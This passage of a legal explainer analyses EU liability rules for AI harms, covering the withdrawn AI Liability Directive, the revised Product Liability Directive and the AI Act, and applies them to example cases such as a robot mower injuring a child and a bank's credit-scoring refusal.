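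The rule would do less for the child in some countries. A German firm that can escape tort liability for its gardener by proving careful supervision could presumably do the same for its robot. The child could still sue a human gardener personally, but not a robot, so the robot's victim would remain worse off. The gap would be wider in Austria, where employers are liable for even less. The bank's customer is better protected, because most disputes over credit, recruitment and insurance arise from a contract or the negotiations for one. There, many legal systems hold a business responsible for its staff even if it supervised them carefully. The rule therefore works best in the cases that the other three options don't address.

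### What counts as a mistake

An employer is normally liable for an employee's wrongdoing, so applying the same rule to software would require courts to decide when software has done something wrong. The expert group proposed judging software by the standard for human helpers at first, then by the performance of comparable technology on the market once machines prevent harm better than humans do.

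Suppose a bank's clerks wrongly reject 8 of every 100 creditworthy applicants, its software rejects 3, and the best software on sale rejects 2. Because the bank's software makes fewer errors than the clerks, a court would compare it with the best software. But the best software may reject two different people, so all three applicants rejected by the bank could say that the best software would have approved them. The bank might then be liable for a refusal that no court would have called negligent if a clerk had made it. That goes beyond ensuring that AI leaves nobody worse off, and it could discourage banks from replacing clerks with software that makes fewer errors.

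Software also makes different mistakes from people. Buiten and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that causes fewer accidents overall but misses a white truck in bright light, which a human driver would easily see. They conclude that courts judging whether a product is defective should look at the error rate across all systems running the same algorithm. Buiten (2023), in *Product Liability for Defective AI*, likewise wants courts to settle on an acceptable failure rate for autonomous systems.

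An error rate makes sense for a manufacturer, who designs one system for thousands of users, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the bank was wrong to refuse the business owner. For her, the better test is whether the decision would have been negligent if a clerk had made it with the same information. If the software misread her tax return, that test is easy to apply, and the bank's low overall error rate shouldn't matter. If the software rejected her because of a statistical pattern that no clerk would have looked for, there is no human standard to apply. Wendehorst calls the attribution rule "fairly straightforward", which is true of the principle but not of cases like this one.

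### Why the Commission left it out

Wendehorst thinks the most plausible explanation is that a rule covering every kind of AI mistake would cut across consumer protection, discrimination and data protection, and so across too many areas of responsibility inside the EU institutions. This is her inference, and she cites no official who said so.

Another possible explanation is that countries differ widely on when to compensate pure economic loss. Koch and colleagues themselves advised the Commission not to interfere with those differences. They objected in particular to the category of immaterial harm with a verifiable economic loss in Parliament's draft, and recommended dealing with cases like biased recruitment software separately from any general liability law. This advice seems to conflict with Wendehorst's regret, in the explainer, that the Commission avoided a cross-cutting solution.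 The two positions are compatible if the attribution rule determines only whose mistake it was and each country decides which losses to compensate. But then the business owner would still get nothing in a country that wouldn't compensate her for a clerk's mistake.

The consultation can't show whether people wanted the rule, because the Commission didn't include it among the possible solutions. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the Commission received 233 responses from 21 member states and some countries outside the EU. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported both easing the burden of proof and strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate. They were more supportive of easing the burden of proof, especially the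 smaller companies, but warned against shifting it completely.

These respondents chose to take part, and they averaged at most about eleven per country represented. Their answers are decent evidence of what organised groups wanted and how they argued for it, but they don't show what share of Europeans favoured strict liability or how often injured people failed to prove their claims. The European Commission did have a representative survey from 2020, in which 43% of companies that planned to use AI but hadn't yet started named liability as an external obstacle. That survey measured businesses' worries, not the experience of people harmed by AI systems.

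## Checking her forecasts against the law that followed

Wendehorst expected the AI Liability Directive to be cautious, with no strict liability and only limited help with proof. She thought it would do nothing for people like the bank's customer, and she doubted whether such a modest law would be worth having. Readers could soon check most of this against the Commission's proposal.

### A directive without strict liability

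The forecast of a directive deserves little credit, because the Commission had already announced the measure under that name. Wendehorst left open the harder question of whether member states could go further. The Commission decided that they could keep or introduce rules that were better for claimants, such as strict liability or a full reversal of the burden of proof. Businesses that had hoped for protection against strict national laws would not have got it.

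Her forecast on strict liability was riskier, since Parliament had asked for strict liability and many groups in the consultation supported it. She expected the European Commission to hold back because a war and a looming economic crisis had made politicians reluctant to burden businesses. The Commission did worry about hampering innovation, but it also gave reasons that had little to do with the economy, namely that national traditions differed and that the AI products that might justify strict liability were not yet widely available.

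Article 5 of the proposal deferred the decision on whether operators of some AI systems should be strictly liable and insured. Member states would have had two years to turn the directive into national law, and the Commission would then have had another five to report on the question. The report could therefore have taken seven years, and any new rules would have followed it.

### Getting hold of the evidence

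Article 3 covered disclosure only for high-risk AI systems. That was more useful to the bank's customer than to the child, because the draft AI Act listed credit scoring as high-risk, while the status of a robot mower was unclear.

The customer would first have asked the bank or the software company for evidence about the system. If they refused, she could have gone to court before suing anyone, if she had enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could have ordered them to preserve records such as log files and to hand over evidence that was necessary and proportionate. It would have had to protect trade secrets. Once she had sued the bank, she could have obtained evidence from the software company only after making every proportionate attempt to get it from the bank.

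If the bank then disobeyed the court, the judge would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The bank could still have tried to rebut this presumption. Refusing the customer's first, private request would not have triggered it.

Letting people see evidence before suing was probably the most useful part of the proposal, because without it they may not be able to tell whether a €10,000 software analysis is worth buying.

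### The presumed causal link

In a fault claim over AI, the claimant has to connect the defendant's carelessness to what the system did, and what the system did to the harm. Article 4 eased only the first of these steps. A court would have presumed the connection if three conditions were met:

- The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the harm that occurred. The claimant had to prove this, unless the court presumed it because the defendant had withheld evidence.
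- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one.
- The claimant had proved that this output or failure led to the harm.

Suppose the landscaping firm let its mower run outside its permitted area, where it injured the child. The European Commission gives a similar example of a breach that probably influenced the system. The court would have presumed that the breach explained the mower's behaviour unless the firm showed otherwise. If the firm had only forgotten to register the mower with an authority, the presumption would not have applied, because registering it would hardly have changed the mower's course.

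For high-risk systems, the proposal counted only breaches of particular duties in the AI Act, such as a developer using poor training data or a business user ignoring the instructions. The presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court found that proving the link would be excessively difficult.

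Consumers would have had more protection. A neighbour who bought a mower and only switched it on would not have faced the presumption, but he would have if he had materially interfered with its operation or failed to set operating conditions that he was required and able to set. This largely avoided the harsh result for consumers that Wendehorst had worried about.

She correctly forecast limited help with proof, though her example was proof of fault and the Commission mostly eased proof of causation. In the textbook situation, Article 4 would not have helped the child, because the careful firm had committed no fault for the court to link to the accident.

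### What the proposal offered the bank's customer

Wendehorst was slightly too pessimistic about credit scoring. The proposal covered any damage that national fault law would compensate, including pure economic loss, and companies and individuals could both claim. If the customer lived in a country that would compensate her €80,000 loss, she could have used the disclosure rules and the presumption.

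In practice, the proposal might have done little for a claimant suing a bank over credit. It covered only non-contractual claims, which left out many credit disputes. The claimant would also have had to show that the duty the bank breached was directly intended to prevent her kind of loss, which is debatable for rules on data quality.

The European Commission also excluded cases where a person made the decision and the AI system only gave advice. It reasoned that the claimant could trace the harm to a human act, so the AI didn't make causation harder to prove. This reasoning is unconvincing if a loan officer routinely follows a score she can't explain.

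The proposal also did not contain the attribution rule, so her forecast was correct on the point she cared about most. The proposal covered the fault of "a person for whose behaviour the defendant is responsible", but software is not a person. The bank might have been liable if a clerk carelessly fed somebody else's tax return into the system, but if the system misread the right return, the bank could still have defended itself by showing that it had been careful.

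### Withdrawal

Work on the proposal stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act. The Commission sent governments an updated text in July 2024. That September, a study by Parliament's research service recommended a much broader regulation on software liability, combining fault and strict liability. Oberschelp de Meneses's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* describes another study for Parliament, whose recommendations would have removed the need to prove fault for high-risk AI.

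In February 2025, the European Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. Parliament's legal affairs committee still had a timetable with a final vote in February 2026, and Poland, which then chaired the Council of national governments, had expressed interest in continuing. But in May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and urged its colleagues to reject it. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

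People disagree about the reason. Jozef Síkela, a member of the Commission, told Parliament in October 2026 that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council" and no prospect of an agreement soon (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI liability* puts more weight on economic competitiveness and the Commission's drive to simplify technology law. These explanations could both be true, since a Commission that wants to cut rules has little reason to keep pushing for one that governments don't want.

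The internal market committee's opinion is much like Wendehorst's doubt about whether the EU needed another law. The Commission had answered that doubt in 2022 by estimating that the directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. But that figure doesn't measure how many more injured people would have been compensated. Her doubt remains untested because no court ever applied the directive.

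### The fight over reviving it

The argument returned to Parliament on 22 October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into other organisations' computers. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said AI companies should have to pay for harm, just as a manufacturer has to pay if its phone charger explodes. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, and that more regulation would leave European developers further behind their American and Chinese competitors.

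The AI Act does little to meet a demand for compensation. Soares reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, pointed out that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. The new Product Liability Directive, which Síkela mentioned alongside the Act, meets that demand better. For physical injuries and damage to private property, it already treats software much like the charger in van Sparrentak's example.

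The revised Product Liability Directive does not help a company whose computers an AI agent has broken into, because only natural persons can claim under it. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have let the company claim, but the company would still have had to prove fault. Harm during testing is also harder to cover, since product liability normally starts when a company puts a product on the market or into use. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, names testing as one of the points now in dispute. Reviving the 2022 proposal unchanged would therefore give some of its supporters less than they want.

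The pressure comes from liberals as well as the left. In November 2026 Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, held a seminar on chatbots that harm children. Its *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) presents the seminar as exposing gaps in EU law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Wendehorst's discussion of product liability came closest to the law that followed. She described possible changes without predicting that they would happen, and *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces the 1985 directive, contains a version of nearly all of them.

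| What Wendehorst discussed in 2022 | What the 2024 directive provides |
|---|---|
| Courts could infer a defect and causation when an AI product clearly malfunctions | Courts presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the harm, and presume causation if the harm is typical of the defect |
| Defendants could have to disclose technical data or face an inference against them | A claimant who has sued and has a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence; if the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect |
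| The 1985 directive might not cover standalone software | Software is a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity |
| The 1985 directive missed defects caused by later updates or the lack of them | The manufacturer is liable for both while it controls the product, including missing updates needed for safety |
| Product liability law could help enforce the AI Act | Courts presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm |

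For the child, the first row matters most. If a robot mower suddenly turns and runs over her feet, her family can show an obvious malfunction without analysing any code, and the court then presumes a defect. It can also presume causation, because cut feet are a typical result of such a malfunction. The manufacturer can try to rebut both presumptions.

If the mower was following its normal path, the family can use another rule. The court must presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, and the family shows that they are at least likely. The directive doesn't specify how likely, so courts in different countries may apply different thresholds. The existence of a better mower is not enough to make this one defective.

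The manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. But the test now covers scientific knowledge for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that keeps updating its mowers has to follow the research. Member states can remove this defence under certain conditions. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can sue the importer.

The directive also lets people claim compensation for more kinds of damage. It covers the loss of private data and medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter if a chatbot makes a child ill. Wendehorst's example of data loss was a firm's customer records, which the directive excludes because they are professional data. It also still excludes pure economic loss, as Koch and colleagues had recommended.

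Unlike the withdrawn proposal, this is maximum harmonisation, apart from a few exceptions that the directive allows.

### National laws and the December deadline

Member states must pass laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies first supply on the EU market, or put into service, from that day. The original wording, "after 9 December", left out products supplied on that day, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. A mower that reached the market in November 2026 stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone in 2030.

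Six months before the deadline, only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany was among the earlier ones, and its parliament held a first reading of its bill on 4 March 2026. The bill is due to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). The text published by the Bundestag expressly extends product liability to the makers of AI systems.

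Some countries may well be late in putting the directive into national law, and until they do, an injured person normally can't rely on it against a private company. Courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't rewrite a statute that plainly excludes a claim. For a while, two people with the same injury from the same model of mower could have different rights depending on where they live.

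### Rights under the AI Act

The final AI Act gives affected people more rights than the 2021 draft did. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. If a business uses a high-risk system such as credit scoring to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask the business to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act contains no general right to damages, so Wendehorst's complaint about private enforcement still applies.

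The EU has since delayed much of the Act. Parliament approved an amendment in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws. Until then, a claimant can't use a breach of those duties to establish a defect, but can still use breaches of other safety rules.

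### The three scenarios after the deadline

Assume that each product reaches the market after the deadline, in a country that has put the directive into law.

A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car still gets compensation from the owner's insurer in most of the EU. The insurer can then take over the pedestrian's claim against the manufacturer. The new presumptions make that claim easier to win, so more of the cost may shift to manufacturers. The Polish passenger whose friend's car steers into a wall also has a better claim, because she can point to an obvious malfunction.

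The child has a good claim against the manufacturer if the mower suddenly drove at her, and a less certain one if it was following its normal path. The landscaping firm still owes her nothing in most countries, because it took care.

The new directive does not cover the bank customer's €80,000 loss, so she is not much better off than in 2022. Unless she has a claim under national contract or fault law, she still has to rely on data protection or discrimination law.
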